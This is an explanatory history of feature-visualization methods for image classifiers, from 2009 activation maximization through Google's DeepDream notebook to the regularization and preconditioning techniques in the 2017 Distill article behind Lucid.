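# From DeepDream to Lucid: the origins of Google's feature-visualization library

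## Making images that activate a neuron: work from 2009 to 2015

Lucid is an open-source library that generates images showing what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on Google's research blog, and described it as building on the company's earlier DeepDream work. Its history starts in 2009, when four researchers at the University of Montreal published its core method, which starts with random pixels and changes them step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly.

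### From pixels to activations

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through successive layers of learned detectors. In the first layer, each detector, or filter, is a small block of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every other position. The sum at each position, usually with negative values set to zero, is the activation. One detector at one position is a neuron, the same detector at all positions is a channel, and the channels computed together make up a layer. The next layer applies its own filters to these activations, so later detectors respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier ones detect.

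*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines a network whose fifth layer has 256 channels of 13 × 13 neurons, or 43,264 activations for a single image. The last layer has one neuron for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the network. During training, a program runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation computes this direction by working backwards from the output.

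Anyone can inspect a first-layer filter by displaying its weights as a small picture. Deeper filters apply to other activations and not to pixels, so their weights make no picture. Activation maximization gets around this by looking for the image that excites a deep neuron most. If a(x) is the neuron's activation for an image x, the goal is

x* = argmax a(x),

the image x at which a(x) is largest. The usual way to look for it is gradient ascent, which repeats the update

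x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.

The gradient ∂a/∂x lists how much the activation would rise for a small increase in each pixel value, and η sets the step size. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that this is close to training, except that the weights stay frozen and the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the formula in the same form.

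A two-pixel example shows what the method recovers. The neuron has weights w = (3, 4), so its activation on an image x is a(x) = w·x = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Without a limit on x the activation has no maximum, since doubling the pixel values doubles it, so we keep the length of x at 1. The image (1, 0) then gives an activation of 3, and (0, 1) gives 4. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to about (0.96, 0.29) and gives an activation of 4.04. A second step reaches 4.56. The activation climbs toward 5, its value at (0.6, 0.8). No other image of length 1 does better, because w·x is largest when x points in the same direction as w. This image is (3, 4) divided by its length, so the method recovers the neuron's filter, up to scale.

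For a deeper neuron, the gradient changes as the image changes, and gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum that is not the highest one.

### The first optimized images

Changing a network's input by gradient steps predates 2009. In *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, Williams (1986) trained a tiny network to turn spellings into sounds, fixed its weights, and then adjusted the input until the network produced a given sound, in effect using it to turn sounds into spellings. Williams wanted an input that matched a known output, whereas Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted a picture of what a hidden unit (a neuron between input and output) computes. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that set out much of the research behind Lucid, credits the 2009 report with the core idea.

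The Montreal networks learned without labels and were not convolutional. One was a deep belief net, a stack of three layers that each model the output of the layer below. It can also generate sample images. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose layers learn to restore inputs corrupted with noise. Erhan and his colleagues trained both kinds on 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and separately on 100,000 patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels. To visualize a unit, they filled an image with random values between 0 and 1, followed the gradient, and after every step rescaled the image to the average norm (length, as in the two-pixel example) of the training examples.

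They ran this from nine random starts for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the input and could have had many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from. Some third-layer images for digits looked like pseudo-digits, and some units in the autoencoder for natural images detected corners.

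The report compares activation maximization with three alternatives. The first is to search the dataset for the examples that activate a unit most, but someone then has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common. The second, for deep belief nets, is to force a single unit on and draw samples. These samples looked like whole digits or patches, while activation maximization gave something closer to parts. The third, from earlier work by Lee and colleagues, adds up the previous layer's filters, weighted by their connections to the unit. It ignores the nonlinear steps between layers, and it seemed to find only pieces of what activation maximization found. Erhan and colleagues preferred the images from activation maximization, but they had no objective measure for the comparison and judged by eye.

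They also reported that the method broke down on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, where different starting points no longer led to a single maximum. They suspected that their good results depended on simple data, but thought convolutional networks might work on larger images.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took up that case. Their network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Because it learned from labels, they knew in advance which output neuron stood for which class. An earlier team that had applied the Montreal method to an unsupervised network needed a separate set of annotated images to find that out. For a class c with score S_c(I) on an image I, the Oxford group maximized

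S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

The second term is a regularizer, a penalty that here steers the search away from extreme pixel values. It limits the image's norm, as the Montreal work did, but through a penalty instead of a fixed value. In the two-pixel example, maximizing w·x − λ‖x‖² gives x = w/(2λ), which for λ = 2.5 is again (0.6, 0.8). The method started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result, since the network took inputs with that average subtracted.

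They had to choose which output to maximize. A classifier ends with a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), with the sum running over all classes k.

Simonyan and colleagues maximized a class's score before the softmax, rather than its probability. An optimizer can raise the probability by lowering the scores of other classes, without adding anything to the image that belongs to the class of interest. For example, if two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises that probability to over 99%, although the first score hasn't changed. When they tried maximizing the probability, the results were visually weak.

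*Feature Visualization* also reports better results from maximizing the score than the softmax probability, but suggests a different reason, that the softmax may be harder to optimize through. Maximizing the score has a drawback, however. An image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey, so it may not show what is particular to the class.

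The Oxford images contained recognizable pieces, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and often showed several aspects of a class in one picture. Features tended to repeat across the frame, and the images did not look like photographs.

### High scores from illegible images

A year later, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed how far from legible an image could be and still score well. The images were made with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, picked one at random, mutated it, and used the result to replace the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. One version mutated pixels individually, while another mutated a small formula-like network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The researchers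 had hoped the second version would produce recognizable objects, since people had already bred recognizable pictures with the same encoding.

On a digit classifier, both versions produced images that look nothing like digits but were classified with 99.99% confidence. The pixel version did less well on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, its images had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, though 45 classes exceeded 99%. The pattern-making version reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. For comparison, the same network's median confidence on 50,000 real validation photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on those it classified correctly. Gradient ascent on the softmax output, without a regularizer, also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

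The gradient-free results matter most for feature visualization because they show that the problem is the objective, not the optimizer. A very different search method produced the same kind of images as gradient ascent. Many images produce very high activations, and most of them are not pictures of anything. Nguyen and colleagues favoured the explanation that a classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, but not how probable the image itself is. It divides the space of possible images among its classes, and the region belonging to "starfish" can be far larger than the small part of it that photographs of starfish occupy.

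The images did, however, contain some features of the objects the network saw in them. The starfish image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball image had red stitching on white. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the confidence a little, which suggests that the network relied more on local features than on an object's overall shape. Some images also fooled a second network. AlexNet, which has a different design, gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, the Google classifier later used for DeepDream. Adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class lowered the median confidence for new ones from 88.1% to 11.7% on ImageNet, but for the digit classifier it was still 99.15% at the fifteenth network in the retraining series.

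### Penalties for unnatural images

If high activation does not single out legible images, something else has to. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, worked on a neighbouring problem, reconstructing a photograph from the activations it causes in one layer. Writing Φ(x) for the layer's activations on an image x, and Φ₀ for those of the original photograph, they minimized

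‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

Replace the first term with the negative of one neuron's activation and this becomes activation maximization with a regularizer R, a link the authors themselves draw. Their main regularizer was total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

R(x) = Σ [ (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² ]^{β/2}.

The exponent β affects how sharp changes in brightness are penalized. Suppose brightness rises by 1 along a row, either in a single jump or in two steps of 0.5. With β = 1, both have the same penalty, and the reconstructions showed isolated spikes. With β = 2, the jump has a penalty of 1 and the two steps have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the optimizer spreads changes out. This removed the spikes but also washed out the edges.

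With this penalty, reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognizable photographs, though blurrier for deeper layers. Those from the fully connected layers had rearranged parts. One flamingo, for example, became several at different positions and sizes. For the last layer, weakening the penalty by cutting λ from 50 to 0.5 made the reconstructions match the activations more closely, reducing the average error from 8.5% to 5.3%, but at low settings the images barely resembled natural ones.

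The conflict remains. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat it as a trade-off between activating a feature strongly and staying close to the distribution of natural images. They argue that hand-made regularizers can introduce artifacts of their own.

Yosinski and colleagues brought several penalties together in June 2015. They wrote the update as

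x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x),

where r is any operation that makes the image slightly more regular after each gradient step. They used four: shrinking all pixel values, blurring, setting pixels of small magnitude to zero, and setting to zero the pixels that contribute little to the activation. No single setting was obviously right, so they tried 300 random combinations and chose four that complemented one another. One gave sparse outlines, another smoother shapes. By their own account one could nearly always guess a neuron's class from a set of these images, although they had selected the published examples for being interpretable.

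They also offered a tentative reason why blurring helps. In one measurement, first-layer filters for coarse patterns averaged an activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for filters for fine patterns. For the second layer to use both, its connections to the fine filters may need larger weights, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by those weights. Fine detail would then dominate each update to the image.

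They argued more broadly that earlier attempts may have failed just because the penalties were too weak, so the failures did not prove that classifiers lack the information needed to draw objects. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) later supported this argument by optimizing images against CLIP, a family of models that score how well a picture fits a text. Optimizing the pixels directly still gave noise-like patterns, but building the image as a sum of layers from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, and adding random shifts and noise, gave coherent scenes without training any image generator.

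The paper came with an open-source toolbox that showed every channel's activations live as a user moved in front of a webcam. Beside them it showed the optimized images and the nine training images that most activated the selected channel. One channel responded to human and animal faces, though ImageNet has no class for faces. Another responded mainly to dog faces but also to flowers, a response partly visible in its optimized images but not in its top nine photographs.

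On June 18 of the same month, three Google engineers published *Inceptionism*, the blog post that led to DeepDream (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). They began with activation maximization, turning noise into a banana, and reported that it worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in natural images.

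## DeepDream: the 2015 experiment and the code Google released

*Inceptionism*'s first author, Alexander Mordvintsev, joined Google in 2014 as a computer-vision specialist. He worked in Zurich on the SafeSearch team, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. That job had little to do with studying neural networks, and he experimented with image classifiers in his "20 percent time", the day a week that Google let its engineers spend on other projects.

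### A night in May 2015

*DeepDream*, an article adapted from Miller's book *The Artist in the Machine*, tells the story from conversations with Mordvintsev. A noise woke Mordvintsev just after midnight on May 18. While he was up, he saw how to program an idea, sat down to write the code, and stayed up until 2 a.m. working on a report full of images.

Mordvintsev's own version differs a little. He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he woke from a nightmare and at 2 a.m. began an experiment he had been considering for some time. He wanted to try super-resolution, getting a network to add plausible detail to a real image, but the detail it added was not the kind he expected. *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, a page from Kate Vass Galerie, which sells his prints, merges the two versions and puts the nightmare on the night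 of May 18.

Mordvintsev seems to date DeepDream from May 18, 2015. On that day in 2021, he rendered a new picture using the original starting image and network, and Verse, an online art platform, describes the day as DeepDream's sixth anniversary. However, Bailey's gallery of early DeepDream images includes one called *Custard Apple*, dated May 16. This image may come from Mordvintsev's preliminary work. Custard apple is one of ImageNet's classes, and the gallery also shows pictures from a set of 1,000 that he made with an older network, AlexNet, just before DeepDream. If *Custard Apple* is a class image from this earlier work, the dates don't conflict, but no one has confirmed that it is.

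The starting image was a wallpaper photograph of a beagle and a kitten on tree stumps. According to Miller, Mordvintsev used only the part with the kitten. In the resulting image, the kitten had two sets of eyes on its head, another on its haunches, and dog-like features all over its body. Mordvintsev posted several results on an internal Google site and went back to bed. It was late afternoon at Google's California headquarters, and by morning he had many comments from colleagues. One picture reached Reddit before Google had published anything. The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he remembered seeing the "strange creature" there before anyone knew how it was made.

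The June post lists three authors, software engineers Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka and software engineering intern Chris Olah, without specifying what each contributed. It also credits two other engineers, Günther Noack and Matthew McNaughton, with processing some of the pictures. *Art in the Age of Machine Intelligence*, an essay from Google's programme for artists, attributes the technique to Mordvintsev. Tyka seems to have made the images that start from pure noise. Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence’s Dreams Look Like* credits him with one, and Daily.xyz's *Mike Tyka*, an artist profile, mentions early large-scale works made by running DeepDream repeatedly. Olah's part is harder to establish, because 80,000 Hours' introduction to him on its podcast says only that he helped create the visualizations. None of these accounts explains how Olah and Tyka joined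 the project.

### Two ways to use the network

The June post describes two procedures. One is activation maximization for a class, as in the banana example. Mordvintsev and colleagues cited four earlier works for this procedure. They required neighbouring pixels to be correlated but gave no formula for the correlation. They saw such images as a check on training. A fork needs a handle and a few tines, but its size and colour don't matter, and an image generated for the fork class can help show whether the network has learned this.

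Their example of a failed check was the dumbbell class, for which the generated images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that perhaps none of the training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Classification accuracy would not have exposed this problem, since a network that relies partly on arms can still label most photographs of dumbbells correctly.

The pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, however. They show that arms raised the dumbbell score, but gradient ascent adds anything that raises the score, even slightly, so a dumbbell lying alone on the floor might score almost as well. The pictures also don't show what was in the training set. To settle the matter, someone would have to count the arms in the training photographs and compare the network's scores for dumbbells with and without arms.

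A single picture can also miss much of what a class neuron responds to. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and started gradient ascent from that average instead of from noise. From different averages, the same "bow tie" neuron produced a bow tie on a white background, people wearing bow ties, and cats wearing them. Someone who saw only the picture with a person might have concluded that the network could not recognize a bow tie without a wearer. The dumbbell neuron might likewise have produced a bare dumbbell from a different starting image.

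In the other procedure, the user supplies a photograph and picks a layer rather than a class, and the program strengthens whatever that layer already detects in the image. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornament, while higher ones produce whole objects. The effect grows with each pass. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first pass makes it look more like one, so the layer responds more strongly on the next. The photograph also influences the outcome. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

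*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) calls this procedure caricaturization because it exaggerates what is already in the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trace a first version to Simonyan and colleagues, who used it to map which pixels mattered for a class rather than to make pictures.

### The notebook, step by step

On July 1, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released code for the second procedure in *DeepDream* (2015), after programmers and artists had asked how the images were made. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* is a short notebook built on Caffe, a software framework for neural networks. It loads a copy of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and switches on a setting that makes Caffe compute gradients back to the pixels. It also subtracts the average ImageNet colour from the image, as the network requires. The rest of the code consists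 of two functions.

The first function, `make_step`, changes the image once. It starts by applying jitter, which shifts the image horizontally and vertically, each by a random whole number of pixels between −32 and 32. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The function then runs the image through the network up to the chosen layer, by default a middle one called `inception_4c/output`.

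The next line sets the objective:

`dst.diff[:] = dst.data`

Here `dst.data` holds the layer's activations, and `dst.diff` is where Caffe expects the gradient of the objective with respect to those activations. The line copies one into the other. To see which objective this implies, take half the sum of the squared activations:

L = ½ Σ aᵢ², so ∂L/∂aᵢ = aᵢ.

The gradient for each activation is the activation itself, so the code only has to copy the numbers. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of 3 and 1. Then L = ½(9 + 1) = 5. Raising the first activation by 0.1 adds 0.305 to L, while raising the second by the same amount adds 0.105. Their gradients are in the ratio 3 to 1, and a neuron with an activation of zero has a gradient of zero. If the objective were the plain sum of the activations, both neurons would have the same gradient. Squaring gives the largest gradient to whatever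 the layer already detects most strongly, which accounts for the runaway effect with the bird in the cloud.

The notebook's text describes the objective as the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The norm's gradient is aᵢ/‖a‖, which is each activation divided by the same number. Because the code later rescales the gradient, maximizing the norm changes the image in the same way as maximizing the sum of squares.

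The one difference in Mahendran and Vedaldi's version is that they record the activations of the original photograph once and use them as fixed weights throughout, so the optimization keeps exaggerating what was in the photograph. DeepDream recomputes the weights from the altered image at every step, so a dog's eye that appears at the fifth step affects what grows at the sixth.

Backpropagation then carries the gradient from the layer down to the pixels, giving a list g with one number per colour value, and the code updates the image:

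x ← x + 1.5 · g / mean(|g|).

Dividing by the average size of the gradient makes each step equally large, whichever layer the user picks. If g were (0.02, −0.01, 0.03), its average size would be 0.02, and the three values would change by 1.5, −0.75 and 2.25. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a single step is barely visible. Finally, the function undoes the shift and clips values to the permitted range.

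Although the shift is undone each time, the network sees the picture at a different offset at every step, chosen from 65 × 65 = 4,225 possibilities. Jitter probably helps because fine patterns that excite the layer only at one exact alignment grow at one step and fade at the next, while shapes that work at any offset keep growing. When Mahendran and Vedaldi added jitter to their own method and maximized AlexNet's "tree frog" neuron, they obtained larger and crisper structures.

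The second function, `deepdream`, repeats the step at several image sizes, or octaves. It shrinks the photograph three times, each time by a factor of 1.4, and starts with the smallest copy. After ten steps it subtracts the shrunken photograph from the result, which leaves only the detail the network has added. It enlarges this detail to the next size, adds it to the photograph at that size, and takes another ten steps. The four octaves take 40 steps in all. The notebook's example is a picture of the sky, 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high.

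| Octave | Image size in pixels | Width in the final image of a pattern drawn 100 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 275 |
| 2 | 522 × 294 | 196 |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 140 |
| 4 | 1,024 × 575 | 100 |

The layer's detectors cover the same number of pixels at every octave, so a pattern added to the smallest copy takes up over a quarter of the picture's width. Later octaves fill it in with smaller patterns, which is how an animal's flank gets covered in eyes. The photograph stays sharp because the code enlarges only the added detail and starts from a fresh copy of the photograph at each size. Super-resolution also enlarges an image and uses a network to supply the missing detail, so the design is consistent with Mordvintsev's recollection of how he started.

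The notebook keeps images natural by starting from a photograph, shifting it, and working from coarse to fine, without the penalty on unnatural images that methods of the preceding years used. It also leaves out the class images, although Google invited readers to change the objective.

The last part of the code runs `deepdream` on its own output 100 times, cropping the frame to the central 95% of its width and height after each run and enlarging it to full size. By the end, the centre has been magnified roughly 170 times and nothing of the original sky remains. Its developers noted that some patterns kept recurring whatever the starting point. In the June post, the same loop had started from noise and produced scenes that came entirely from the network.

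### Why the images fill with dogs

GoogLeNet learned from the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition, more than 100 of which are dog breeds, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). To tell a whippet from a papillon, a network needs many detectors for muzzles, ears and fur. When DeepDream amplifies the strongest responses in a middle layer, many of those responses come from detectors for parts of dogs.

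Rhizome, a digital-art organization, gave a slightly different explanation in the weeks after the release. It pointed to a bonus task in the 2012 competition that asked entrants to distinguish 120 dog breeds. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe that task as separate from the main classification task. The breeds in the main task's list of classes are enough to explain the dogs.

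Several people changed the training data, which is a good test of this explanation. The same algorithm produced buildings and landscapes when applied to a network trained on MIT's collection of photographs of places. Klingemann trained a network on album covers, with skulls as one of its categories, and it tended to turn faces into skulls. So DeepDream's images reflect what a network has learned, but they depend heavily on which classes the training set contains and how many of them look alike.

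### What was new

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues held a network's weights fixed and ran gradient ascent on the input. They had already maximized hidden units, so stopping partway through the network wasn't new in DeepDream either. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions at Oxford also came from changing the image. Miller is therefore wrong to describe keeping the connections fixed and letting the image change as Mordvintsev's great idea, and wrong to say that the Oxford group adjusted the connections.

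Only part of DeepDream was new. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the Google post with jitter, as do Nguyen and colleagues. They also credit it with exploring caricaturization extensively, which showed what kinds of structure different layers respond to, and with showing that a classifier could make attractive pictures. The notebook added a working procedure that computes a whole layer's response to a photograph at each step and uses it to change the photograph, repeating this at four sizes. These techniques were simple, but no earlier method had produced images like DeepDream's.

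KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google’s Neural Net* counted 2,324 comments on the June post, some from frightened readers. Neurocritic (2015) reported that by mid-July people had made over 300,000 images on a single website that ran the code. Artists including Memo Akten, Gene Kogan and Kyle McDonald took up the technique, and Tyka (2016), in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, announced an exhibition and auction of 29 works in San Francisco. Bailey thought the style had turned to kitsch within months because anyone could produce it with an app. Mordvintsev disagreed. People had told him that DeepDream drew them into machine learning, and he had since found "a beautiful universe of patterns" in the same network by being more selective about what he amplified.

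## From dream images to pictures of single neurons, 2016 to 2017

DeepDream amplifies a whole layer at once, so its pictures mix the responses of hundreds of channels. Someone who sees a dog's eye appear in a cloud can't tell which channel produced it. Over the next two years several researchers, some of them from the DeepDream team, asked the narrower question of what a single channel detects. The copy of GoogLeNet that Google released for TensorFlow, its neural-network framework, has 7,548 channels in 59 layers, according to *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*.

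Looking at photographs only partly answers this question. Audun Øygard, who had adapted the DeepDream code, gives an example in *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016). The photographs that activated one channel most strongly showed dogs, but the image he optimized for it mainly showed the pattern on a dog's muzzle. Photographs also contain whatever usually appears alongside the thing a channel detects, while gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation.

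### Where the noise comes from

Plain gradient ascent on one channel produces a picture full of high-frequency noise, patterns that alternate between light and dark every few pixels. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) trace part of this noise to strided convolutions, which move a filter several pixels at a time.

Suppose a filter is 3 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time. Along a row it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixel 3 twice and pixel 4 only once, so backpropagation adds up twice as many terms for pixel 3. In two dimensions the counts multiply, and some pixels get four times as many terms as others. The gradient then contains a checkerboard pattern unrelated to what the channel detects. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small window, probably adds a less regular pattern, since the gradient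 flows back only to the position that held the maximum.

The three researchers found that DeepDream produced severe artifacts without jitter and milder ones with it, because jitter shifts the checkerboard to different pixels at each step and it partly cancels out. The researchers credit Tyka with noticing the connection. They also suspected that optimizing many features at once helps DeepDream reduce the artifacts, a benefit that is lost with a single-channel objective.

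The gradient can't be the only cause, though, because the fooling images produced by evolution without gradients in 2014 were mostly illegible too. *Feature Visualization* says the causes are not fully understood.

### Blurring and filtering the image

Yosinski and colleagues had used blur as one of four penalties, but Øygard relied on it much more heavily. In 2015 he combined Google's DeepDream code with changes by Kyle McDonald to draw ImageNet classes from noise, and released the program as *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*. The program blurs the image between gradient steps and gradually narrows the blur, so broad shapes form before details. In one stage of *deepdraw mixing classes*, a version that draws a gibbon and a poncho in the same picture, the blur's width falls from 0.44 to 0.304 over ten steps.

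*Feature Visualization* credits Øygard with blurring the gradient, but his own account and Tyka's both compare the blur to a smoothness penalty on the image. Blurring the image reduces fine detail at every step, including detail from earlier steps, whereas blurring the gradient only slows the growth of new detail, so an edge that the gradient reinforces at every step can still build up.

Øygard's method worked best on VGG-S, a network with only five convolutional layers. He counted about 50 dog-related channels among the 512 in the last of these layers, and only one that clearly detected cats. On GoogLeNet, the centre of each image usually seemed to show what the channel detected, but the edges filled with random detail like DeepDream's. He guessed, but did not test, that each layer discards information about pose and lighting, which the optimization then has to fill in, and that the errors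 add up with depth.

In February 2016 Tyka published *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, which credits Øygard and McDonald with the idea of filtering. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, as a blur does, but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different brightness. In its standard form, the weight of pixel q in the average for pixel p is

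k(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ_s²) · exp(−(x_p − x_q)² / 2σ_r²),

where the first factor depends on distance and the second on brightness. Take a row with values 10, 12, 10, 200, 202, 200. A plain three-pixel average turns the third value into 74 and smears the edge. If σ_r is 20, the neighbour at 200 has almost no weight, and the result is about 11. The small fluctuation shrinks and the edge stays. *Feature Visualization* rates this as only a slight improvement on blurring. The filter still smooths away faint texture along with faint noise.

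### Mordvintsev's TensorFlow notebook

Mordvintsev's notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (2016) corrects the gradient instead of filtering the image. It builds up the method in three versions, all of which maximize the mean activation of one channel.

The simplest starts from a slightly noisy grey image of 224 × 224 pixels and takes 20 steps, dividing the gradient by its standard deviation at each step. It reads the channel's output before the network sets negative values to zero, because a channel that starts below zero would otherwise have no gradient. Øygard had solved the same problem by changing the network to let a fraction of each negative value through.

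The second version works at three sizes, 224, 313 and 438 pixels, and takes ten steps at each. It has no photograph to preserve, so it enlarges the whole picture between sizes. For very large images, it computes the gradient in 512-pixel tiles to save memory and shifts the image randomly to prevent seams between them.

The result was better but still consisted mostly of fine patterns. Mordvintsev considered blurring the image at every step, which holds back the fine patterns until the coarse ones catch up, but this takes more steps. He decided to boost the coarse part of the gradient directly. The third version does this with a Laplacian pyramid, a standard way of splitting an image into frequency bands:

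1. Blur the gradient with a 5 × 5 filter and keep every second pixel in each direction. This leaves a half-size copy with only the coarser structure.
2. Enlarge the copy to the original size and subtract it from the gradient. The difference is the finest band.
3. Apply both steps to the half-size copy, and continue until there are four bands of detail and a coarse remainder.
4. Divide each of the five parts by its root mean square, so that all have the same strength.
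5. Enlarge the remainder, add the next finer band, and repeat up to full size.

For example, the gradient across a row of four pixels might be (5, −3, 5, −3). Its coarse part is the average, (1, 1, 1, 1), and its fine part is (4, −4, 4, −4), which is four times as strong. Dividing each part by its root mean square gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which sum to (2, 0, 2, 0). An ordinary step would mostly add stripes, but this one adds brightness and stripes equally.

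With this change, ten steps at each size gave a smooth, colourful image within seconds on a graphics processor. The notebook also maximizes the sum of two channels, which often mixes their patterns, and ends by reproducing DeepDream.

### Images from a generator network

A different approach gave far more realistic pictures. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped optimizing pixels and used a second network, a generator, to draw the image. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations they cause in a late layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. It takes a list of numbers y, called a code, and returns an image G(y). To visualize a neuron h with activation Φ_h, the method looks for the code that maximizes

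Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005.

The gradient passes from the neuron back through the classifier to the image, and then through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed. The method also clips each number in the code to a range based on activations from real photographs. The search covers only images the generator can produce, which excludes most noise.

A detail in a generated image could come from either the generator or the classifier. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary and half made from altered photographs. For one classifier they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The same generator produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, so it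 does not simply make every image look like a normal photograph.

This rules out the crudest form of the worry but not the subtler ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue, for example, that grass in the image for "lawn mower" suggests that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs in which mowers stand on grass, so it may add grass whether or not the neuron responds to it. None of the three tests covers that case. Image quality fell when the team visualized GoogLeNet, and fell further for ResNet, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's. They suggested that the generator and classifier might be poorly matched, or that gradients might degrade in deeper networks.

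### Objectives and transformations in the 2017 article

In November 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in the online journal Distill. They did not use a generator because they wanted everything in a picture to come from the classifier. The article sets out the possible objectives side by side. Here a(x, y, z) is the activation of channel z at position (x, y), and S_c and P_c are the score and probability of class c.

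| Objective | Quantity to maximize | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | a(x, y, z) | What excites one detector at one position |
| Channel | Mean of a(x, y, z) over all positions | What excites that detector anywhere |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Sum of a(x, y, z)² over positions and channels | What the layer responds to most strongly |
| Class score | S_c | Evidence for a class |
| Class probability | P_c | Evidence for a class and against the others |

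Most of the article's images use the channel objective. The three researchers also suggested that optimizing class probabilities gives poor images because the softmax is hard to optimize through. They tested this with an equivalent objective that is usually easier to optimize, but it seemed no better, which counts against their explanation.

Their main defence against noise, apart from the new coordinates described below, was transformation robustness. If τ is a random small change to the image, such as a shift or a rotation, the objective becomes the average activation over all such changes:

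maximize E_τ[ a(τ(x)) ].

The program doesn't compute this average. It draws a new τ at each step and follows the gradient for that one. DeepDream's jitter is the special case in which τ is a shift. For most images in the article, each step applied these changes in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
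4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The optimization ran for 2,560 steps, compared with 30 in the 2016 notebook. It used Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is a standard optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step based on the recent size of its gradient.

### Gradient ascent in other coordinates

The article's contributions section describes preconditioning as probably its biggest technical advance. Mordvintsev had found that equalizing the gradient's frequencies changed the pictures radically. Olah reinterpreted this as adaptive gradient ascent in a different basis, which means that the image is described in different coordinates and the step sizes adjust to the strength of the gradient.

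Suppose we describe an image x by other numbers z, with x = Mz for some matrix M. If g is the gradient for the pixels, the gradient for z is Mᵀg. A step of size η in z therefore changes the image by

η M Mᵀ g.

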